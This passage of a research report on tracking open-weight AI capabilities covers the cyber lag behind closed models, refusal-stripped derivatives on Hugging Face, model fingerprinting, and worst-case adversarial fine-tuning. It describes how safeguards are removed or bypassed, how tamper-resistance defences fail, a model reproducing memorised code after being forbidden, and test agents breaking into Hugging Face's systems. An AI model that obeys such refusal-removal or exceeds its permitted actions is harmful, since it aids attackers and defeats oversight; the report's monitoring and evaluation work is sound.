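These sources differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI's cyber figures fell between 2025 and 2026, Epoch's general figure rose slightly, and the forum analysis shows the gap growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Each estimate depends on a handful of leading open models, so one strong release can move it by a month or more. Defenders could reasonably assume that a cyber ability could reach open weights about four months after a closed model shows it. Many abilities will take longer, but defenders who prepare for the average delay will be late about half the time.

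### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from commercial release and offered for defensive work (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier could not be used to predict whether they would repeat this jump.

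The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon came close to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on August 14, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the release of its weights after two weeks of safety checks, so around August 28. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared the two models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From April 7 to August 28 is 143 days, or 4.7 months. Counting to the announcement instead gives 4.2 months.

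Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued publicly that such models are dangerous, so similar results from others make its findings more credible. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to CAISI's July report. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reported 54%, Japan's AI Safety Institute measured 52%, and CAISI got about 61% by taking the best of three attempts at each task.

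Epoch found a longer cyber lag, of 6 to 7 months, probably in part because it used a broader set of tests. A model can match Mythos Preview on one exploit test without matching it across fifteen benchmarks. If GLM-5.3's combined score only matched that of closed models from early February, its lag would be 6.7 months, in line with Epoch's figure. GLM-5.3 is also a favourable case, since it was the strongest open model for cyber at the time, and an average over several open releases would include weaker ones.

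In Z.ai's own results, how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5, a later restricted model from Anthropic, depends on the task. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led 78% to 54%. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was more than eight months before GLM-5.3 became available to download.

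A jump in closed models' scores also means that a small change in an open model's score can greatly change its lag, as measured by release dates. Suppose that no closed model scored between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on some test. An open model released on August 28 that matched Opus 4.6 would be 6.7 months behind. If it scored one point higher, Mythos Preview would be the earliest closed model to do as well, and the lag would drop to 4.7 months, although the open model might still be far weaker than Mythos Preview. Evaluators should therefore report the remaining difference in scores along with the lag in months.

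Kimi K3, which came out between the two GLM models, had a gap of this kind. UK AISI and CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and got further through the simulated network. But ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 could complete the attack, but less reliably than the best closed models. It succeeded once, while they succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

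In the Japanese institute's test, GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice on 7 of the 41 flaws, with one attempt at each. It also reached the test's top tier on an eighth flaw, while GLM-5.2 reached that tier on none. On a second test, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. The gain is small, but it means an open-weight model could now do something its predecessor could not. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 21 of the 41 flaws across two versions of the test, so GLM-5.3 was probably still behind on the hardest part. A monitoring team should record how often each model reaches the dangerous outcome as well as its average score, and should treat the first success as a separate event.

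eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training. That training included practice on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The base model had been public since June. Few outsiders can match Z.ai's resources, but anyone who rated the danger of GLM-5.2 by its June scores would have missed what about ten more weeks of work could add.

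GLM-5.3's release mattered more to most attackers than the 4.7-month lag suggests, because they had never had access to Mythos Preview. Evaluators usually test closed models with the developer's outer safeguards switched off, which shows a model's full ability but not what a customer could get from it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) then showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could compromise recent versions of Firefox, so the ability extends beyond benchmarks.

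### How the estimates go wrong

Weak elicitation can make an open model look much further behind than it is. In the first run by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute checked the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades submissions, so it could not score on them. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the scaffold handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2 to 3.37.

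Both runs used the same weights. If the Japanese institute had trusted the first run, it would have told defenders that Z.ai's new model was worse at building exploits than the old one. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own results for GLM-5.2, a check that could catch some faults of this kind. Evaluators can agree quite well when their settings are sound. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's corrected run, 21% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment with UK AISI.

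Contamination usually has the opposite effect. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. If this inflates the open models' scores more than the closed ones', the lag looks too short. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, that would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test it had written, which implies a lag of more than four months. ExploitBench has a similar problem because the flaws it uses are already public, so a model may have seen descriptions of them or working exploits during training.

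Models can also reach correct answers in ways that defeat the purpose of a test. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. This broke no rules, but a model that has memorised the original program can spot an alteration without much skill at finding flaws. In a separate test, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce memorised code, and the model repeatedly did so. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't help, because the memorised code is in the weights. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so it is unclear whether this makes the lag look longer or shorter. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using private code, or code written after the model's training ended.

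Unreleased closed models cause a different error. A frontier lab may have a capability for weeks or months before announcing it, so the true interval between the first closed model and the first open one is longer than the measured lag. The extra time does little to help defenders, because they can't start preparing until the lab tells them about the capability. If the lab publishes nothing, an open model may seem to be the first to reach a level that a private model passed long before.

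### What the lag can and can't predict

GLM-5.3 provides a rough test of whether past lags can be used for forecasting. If UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is counted from April 7, an open-weight model would be expected to match Mythos Preview between August 7 and November 7. UK AISI did not make this forecast itself. GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, near the start of that window. One success is weak evidence, especially since GLM-5.3 closely matched Mythos Preview on building exploits but less clearly on other tasks. A monitoring team could build a better record by writing down a predicted window each time a closed model passes a dangerous-capability test, then checking when an open-weight model passes the same test.

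The method's main limit is that it can only predict capabilities that a closed model showed first. It could not have predicted the toxic molecules of 2021, because no frontier lab had done the same thing before, so there was no date from which to measure the lag.

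## Finding modified models on hosting sites

To catch an ability that hasn't already appeared in a closed model, a monitoring team has to look at the models people are making outside the frontier labs. People who fine-tune or merge open-weight models often publish the results on Hugging Face, a hosting site that held 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. A repository is a set of files with its own page, usually for one model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all of these repositories for hidden malware, so a team can feasibly list them all. Testing them all for dangerous capabilities isn't feasible, so most of the team's work is choosing the few to test.

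### Collecting new uploads

Every repository has metadata that a program can collect. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), this metadata includes the uploader's name, the creation date, descriptive tags, and the numbers of likes and downloads. Many uploaders also write a model card, which describes the model in prose.

Surveys of modified models usually start by searching this text for telltale words. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used 18 search terms and found 8,608 repositories. One term was "abliterated", a common label for a model whose weights someone has edited to stop it refusing requests. Another was "roleplay", which also matches harmless storytelling models.

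For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown.

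Journalists have published simpler counts in an NPR story on WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), and in Stokel-Walker's article for the online publication Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

| Source | What it counted | Repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokhansanj, October 2025 | Matches for 18 search terms | 8,608 |
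| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets, from 55 search terms | 12,360 |
| WYSU, May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

These counts halved between March and July 2026 because the later ones used far fewer labels, so they don't show that the number of modified models fell. A growth estimate needs the same search at both dates. On that basis, WYSU reports a rise in abliterated models from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. That increase followed the release of Heretic, a free program that removes a model's refusals with a single command. The increase is good evidence that removing refusals had become easier, but it does not indicate that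 the resulting models had become more capable.

Labels can also be false. In November 2026, someone uploaded two "uncensored" models as bait, with a Windows trojan hidden in the files. Someone can also hide a dangerous model by giving it a dull name. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies large-scale discovery as the biggest barrier to studying how criminals use such models. According to 10a Labs, the study started from a small set of known cases, mapped how models are connected, and found about 11,000. Searching by connections is more likely than searching by keyword to find a model that nobody advertises.

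### Fewer refusals or more ability

Most of the models in these surveys differ from their parent models in which requests they comply with, rather than in capability. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion. But when a small model complies with a request to write an attack program, its limited capability still limits the quality of the program.

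Uploaders' claims make it hard to tell whether a modified model has new abilities or only refuses less. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative whose creator advertised that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and another whose creators said they had tested it generating working ransomware. Neither claim is evidence of a new ability, because GLM-5.3 could already build working exploits. To count as more capable, the derivatives would have to outperform the original GLM-5.3 with the original's refusals removed or bypassed.

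A surge of models without refusals is therefore mainly a warning about use, since anyone can download them. 10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications built around such models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Even the nine dedicated malware generators were conventional programs running on weights that others had published, and the malicious part came from their instructions and tools.

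Merges are more likely than most uploads to have new abilities, because people often make them to combine the strengths of different models, such as better reasoning. They made up only 4.4% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey. A derivative also deserves attention if its creator trained it on unusual data from a risky field or reports higher scores than the parent's on difficult tasks. The parent's strength matters too. About 41% of the surveyed repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. A team looking for advanced hacking skill can skip most of the small models, although one trained for a narrow scientific task might still matter.

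About 338 originals appear each month, or 11 a day, so one person could read every model card. The team could then give each shortlisted model and its parent the same practice exercises, chosen so that neither is likely to refuse. If the scores match, the derivative has probably only lost its refusals. If the derivative does clearly better, it needs a full evaluation. The team should also test a few models picked at random to see what the shortlist misses.

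### Finding a model's parents

That comparison requires knowing the parent model. Hugging Face lets uploaders name it in a tag, and a program can follow these tags from child to parent to build a family tree. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, uses this method to trace derivatives. It counts only those with more than five downloads and leaves out copies repackaged for home computers. Those rules suit a study of adoption but not early warning, because a dangerous derivative may have no downloads on the day it is uploaded.

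Modified models can themselves be modified, sometimes over several generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from the original. The tags that identify a model's parent are incomplete. 10a Labs could not establish the parent of 6.3% of the repositories it examined, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* used four trained annotators to determine, among other things, whether a model derived from another.

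When the tag is missing or false, researchers can use the weights to identify the parent model. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning usually changes existing weights only slightly. Researchers can therefore reduce each model's weights to a compact pattern, called a fingerprint, and measure how similar two fingerprints are. A similarity score near 1 suggests a common ancestor, provided that unrelated models score much lower.

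Such fingerprints survive ordinary changes well. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tested compressed, pruned (with some weights deleted) and merged versions of Qwen models, and its main similarity score stayed between 0.999 and 1.000. The score was just as high for a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The fingerprint therefore identifies Qwen as the source of the starting weights but doesn't reveal the training on R1's text. A second, finer measure fell after heavy compression, pruning or distillation, so it may help show how much someone has changed a model.

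Further training is a harder test of a fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two older weight-based measures dropped clearly on some heavily fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, while its own method stayed close to 1 on all of them. Papers that introduce a method tend to report tests that it passes, so a monitoring team should first try any fingerprint on models whose ancestry it already knows. It should be especially careful with the method in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which identifies a model by its internal pattern of refusal. The method worked on 76 derivatives chosen from the most popular on Hugging Face, but the models that most need tracing are often those whose refusals someone has deliberately removed.

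A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, for instance by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, but these marks are less dependable. *KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both found that fine-tuning completely erased one well-known type. Their results differed on another type, which *DNF* found intact after fine-tuning and *KinGuard* found unreliable. The difference may come from the amount of training, since *KinGuard* used up to 52,000 examples and *DNF* used 5,000 from each of two datasets. Planted marks also depend on the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance method in the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

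Casper and colleagues consider a family tree of all models on Hugging Face not yet feasible, because it would take millions of pairwise comparisons and thousands of new models may arrive each day. A monitoring team can manage with far fewer comparisons. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. Comparing 338 new originals a month with 52 likely parents would take about 18,000 comparisons a month, although the list of parents would need frequent updates.

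Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. Casper and colleagues found that existing methods mostly assumed a single parent, but *modelDNA* (2026) has since proposed a way to break a merge down into its sources. Someone determined to disguise a model's origin can probably still do so. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares provenance methods to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful offender can avoid leaving them. It describes getting hosting sites to adopt the methods as the main obstacle.

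### Following downloads and copies

*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* found that 249 of 714,018 models, or 0.035%, received 80% of downloads. Following a few hundred models therefore covers most public use, but a new ability could easily appear in one of the others.

Download counts can misrepresent how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that one person who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it every time, while a thousand people who use it through a hosting company may add nothing to the count. Some repositories hide their download counts. Hugging Face shows totals for the past month and for all time but no daily history, so a team that wants to spot a sudden rise has to record the numbers itself every day. A popular repository can also be fake. In May 2026 a fake version of an OpenAI privacy tool reached the site's trending list with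 more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) found that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that stole users' data.

Copies of a modified model can reveal more about its likely use than downloads can. After someone removes a model's refusals, other people often compress the result so that it runs on a home computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, and three accounts had made 52% of them. The busiest account takes public requests in about 3,000 discussion threads, which give monitoring teams a rare direct view of what people want to run. Exact copies are easy to trace because identical files produce identical checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents). Compression changes the checksum, so tracing a compressed copy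 requires a fingerprint or an accurate label.

10a Labs found that the number of new GitHub applications began to rise in mid-2025, several months before Heretic multiplied the supply of modified models. The rise coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program and library that lets people install a model with one command. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model's addition to a library like Ollama's is a better sign of future use than its first upload.

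### What stays out of sight

A survey of Hugging Face misses models that people publish elsewhere or keep on their own machines, where anyone planning serious harm would probably keep them. 10a Labs did not cover the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories or direct downloads.

Some enthusiasts now share models through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises copies that nobody can take down. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only service that gives extra credit for sharing models with only one surviving copy. On November 30, 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them models that do not refuse requests. Hugging Face still hosted all the originals, so a survey of that site could still have found them. Such surveys would miss more models if Hugging Face began deleting them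 in large numbers.

Developers sometimes offer a new model anonymously to see how people respond. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then confirmed the model was GLM-5.3 Flash and released its weights. Until then, investigators had no weights to fingerprint and no developer's name to search for. But anyone could send the model questions, so a team that had run its standard tests on popular anonymous models would have had results before the weights were released. Such tests need harmless questions, because the team doesn't know who is reading them.

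### Removals and the argument over them

Hugging Face's content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The policy also covers content that tries to generate malicious code, but it is less clear whether that includes a general model that will write such code because someone has removed its refusals.

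In early October 2026, at most about six weeks after Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights, the company removed a derivative whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. According to Stokel-Walker, the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 model without refusals and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, and other people's models openly marketed for attacks also remained. The company did not explain why it treated these models differently. If it removed the derivative because of its name, uploaders will learn to choose blander names, and keyword searches will find fewer of their models.

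Removing a model from a hosting site seldom eliminates it. 10a Labs recorded 936 compressed copies from one account that later disappeared from the site, and found that copies of those models persisted elsewhere. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the collection on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which may alert the uploader and draw users to the model. A monitoring team should save its evidence before reporting a model and, for serious cases, look for a private contact at the company.

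Critics want the site to do more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that free mass distribution was a different matter. The critics' case is strongest for image tools, where the harm is immediate. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading tools on the site undressed images of a woman in response to a plain request.

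Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, compares AI models to search engines and told NPR that, like other tools, they get used for crime. He also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Security researchers do need models that will discuss attacks. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts that in July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, commercial models refused to process the evidence because of their safeguards. The security team used GLM-5.2 instead and, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials on its own machines. This is a strong argument for open weights, but a weaker one for models that refuse nothing, unless the original GLM-5.2 would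 have refused the work too.

*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of unrestricted models don't justify the risks, since nobody controls a model after its release. It also reports that Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, would like developers to find ways to customise models without removing nearly every limit. A model that dropped only the refusals that obstruct defensive work would meet much of the security researchers' need, but there is no reliable way yet to stop someone else from removing the remaining refusals.

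## Testing how capable a modified model could become

Most published derivatives refuse less than their parent models but are no more capable. Someone with more money and a specific goal might make a more capable one. Worst-case testing estimates how capable it could be. A tester fine-tunes an open-weight model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then scores the result instead of the original. A developer who does this before release can still keep the weights private. Others can do it after release to warn defenders about derivatives that nobody has published yet.

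### What the tester has to choose

OpenAI set the precedent for these tests in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss-120b to be harmful before releasing it. Each choice the researchers made involved an assumption about the adversary.

| Choice | What OpenAI chose | What it assumes about the adversary |
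| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | Biology and cybersecurity | Wants help with biological threats or hacking |
| Training budget | A million dollars or more of GPU time, with OpenAI's best methods | Is rich and skilled, but can't build a comparable model from scratch |
| Data | Public and in-house biology datasets; 264 hacking exercises | Can collect specialist material on a similar scale |
| Tools | A web browser and a command line | Uses a simple scaffold |
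| Comparison models | Three other open models as released; OpenAI's closed model o3 | Could otherwise download a rival model or get round a closed model's safeguards |

The tests simulated an adversary with plenty of computing power but limited specialist data and tools. The training budget was generous, since few criminals could spend a million dollars on GPUs, and fewer still could match OpenAI's methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, that the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that better scaffolds might have raised the scores.

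The choice of comparison models matters just as much. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the risk level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 therefore gives a rough idea of how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms. Comparing it with other open models indicates only how much the release would add to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a developer who relies on that comparison alone could approve a long series of releases that each add only a little capability. If each of ten releases scores 3 points above the one before, the last scores 30 points above the model that preceded the first.

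### What OpenAI found

The researchers easily removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. This kind of training does not necessarily lower scores on general science questions.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while it worked. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, and did worse on the other three. On written questions about biological threats, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The trained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of its gains came from no longer refusing and from using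 the browser. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

The model's hacking ability improved much less. The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Training raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain could be due to chance, and o3 still scored higher. The researchers' other methods added at most four percentage points. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints, so the test without hints can't show how far any of them fell short.

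Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses that had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, overlooked hints and gave up too soon. The same exercises might therefore produce a larger gain in a base model that is better at long tasks, so the small gain for gpt-oss is a poor guide to how much later models would gain.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

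OpenAI had an interest in this outcome because it wanted to release the model. But it trained gpt-oss for harm and left the rival open models as they were, which probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the danger from existing open models. The study therefore estimated the worst case for only one of the four open models it tested.

### Later tests, and scores that are lower bounds

Few developers have repeated the exercise. Thinking Machines modified Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters released on July 15, 2026, only by removing its refusals. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes no training in biology or hacking and gives no scores for the modified versions. The company's conclusion that Inkling added little risk is plausible because the model was well behind other open models on some tasks. On one test of coding agents, for instance, it scored 64%, while GLM-5.2 scored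 83%.

Government institutes have mostly tested open models as released. CAISI says it did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in refusals, and it calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because it tried to get past the safeguards only by prompting. By the same reasoning, capability scores are also lower bounds. UK AISI measured hacking ability without special elicitation, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of terrorist misuse by CTC at West Point, included two models without refusals among the 27 tested. CTC asked each question once, with no follow-up, and also describes its figures as lower bounds.

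Refusals probably lowered the hacking scores very little. GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. A larger limitation is that the tests did not include further training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

UK AISI favours worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning, because testing a model's answers alone can't show what capabilities modification would add. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists deliberately retraining models to be harmful before they are released among the priorities for open-weight safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

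### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse some requests afterwards, with far less training, and this doesn't remove the knowledge. Someone can therefore remove the refusals just by changing how the model responds, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the facts and teach them to the model. Thinking Machines points out that much of biology depends on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and may be unable to work out by general reasoning.

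In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could filter training data as a safeguard. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and others without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Running a more selective filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

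On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a test that scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare them. With answers scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

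They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what existing defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which any harmless user might do, quickly undid one of those defences but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

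These are good results for a safeguard, but the attacks were small. Each took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $120 at the price implied by Lu's RSA-260 computation, roughly $3.50 per GPU-hour. An adversary with the million dollars OpenAI assumed could pay for thousands of times as much training on a model of this size. Finding enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the computing, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier the data would be.

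Filtered models can still use documents that someone gives them. Another defence blocked this, but no combination of defences held when someone both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such documents could read them without a model's help, which limits how much the model adds. They tested factual knowledge in small models, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work on a much larger model that can infer some of the missing facts.

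OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that weak filtering of training data may achieve little. The company removed hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not reduced the biology data. Perhaps half the text was enough to teach most of the biology. Wallace and colleagues did not try training gpt-oss on the removed documents, which they list as a way someone might make the model more capable.

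Material on hacking is harder to filter out of training data, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge of software. Filtering can also fail in models trained on genetic sequences rather than text, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

### Defences against retraining

Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist harmful fine-tuning. Papers that propose such defences often report that the defences survive thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences of these kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

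*TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers using different attacks and measures. It provides a common set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight models. Outsiders often can't check a defence at all. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found only two published methods with public defended models to test. It adds that the papers on newer methods all describe defences that harmful fine-tuning can defeat.

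Some attacks involve no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that current defences do not remove harmful knowledge learned in pretraining, so simpler methods can still reach it. The paper proposes a defence that also covers one of those methods, but someone other than its inventors should test this defence too.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes an approach in which the developer keeps a small, safety-critical part of the model locked, for instance by encryption. Its tests exclude attackers who bypass or replace the locked part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That exclusion may be reasonable for casual misusers, but a worst-case test has to include attackers willing to commit those resources.

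A fair test also has to check that the attacked model still works, because a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is not dangerous. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability.

A monitoring team shouldn't lower its worst-case estimate because of a defence until outsiders have tried and failed to break it. The defence may still discourage people with little skill or patience.

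### When a small gain for one tester means little

When a developer trains a model for harm to test how capable it could become, the best score the developer reaches is a lower bound on what the model could reach. Trying another method can only raise that bound, so a small gain doesn't show that others would also gain little. The bound may be close to the true limit if the tester is very good. This is the best argument for taking OpenAI's result seriously, since few outsiders in August 2025 could have trained the model better.

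Outsiders with better data may be able to improve a model more than such tests suggest. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model with 14 billion parameters raised its success on one set of hacking exercises from 72% to 86%. On another set, successes rose from 5 to 17. *Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a team of seven fine-tuned three open-weight models and improved their scores on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, by an average of 23.76%. None of these models was gpt-oss, which had already had extensive training in similar skills and may have had less room to improve. But the results are strong evidence against any general claim that small teams can't make open models much better at hacking.

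Longer training can also make a modified model more capable, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3. Testers should therefore publish how the score changed during training. If it was still rising when they stopped, an adversary who trained for longer would probably get a higher score. If it had levelled off, more of the same training would add little, although different data might still raise the score.

New techniques can appear after the test. In January 2026, for example, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* described gains in dangerous capability from training open models on a stronger model's seemingly harmless answers.

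Testers can check their own skill on a model known to have room for improvement. GLM-5.2 would suit this purpose in cybersecurity, because its successor, GLM-5.3, shows how much additional training could improve it. If a team's method barely improves GLM-5.2, a small gain on another model is weak evidence that the other model is near its limit. That evidence is stronger if the method recovers a good part of the difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

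### Retesting on a schedule

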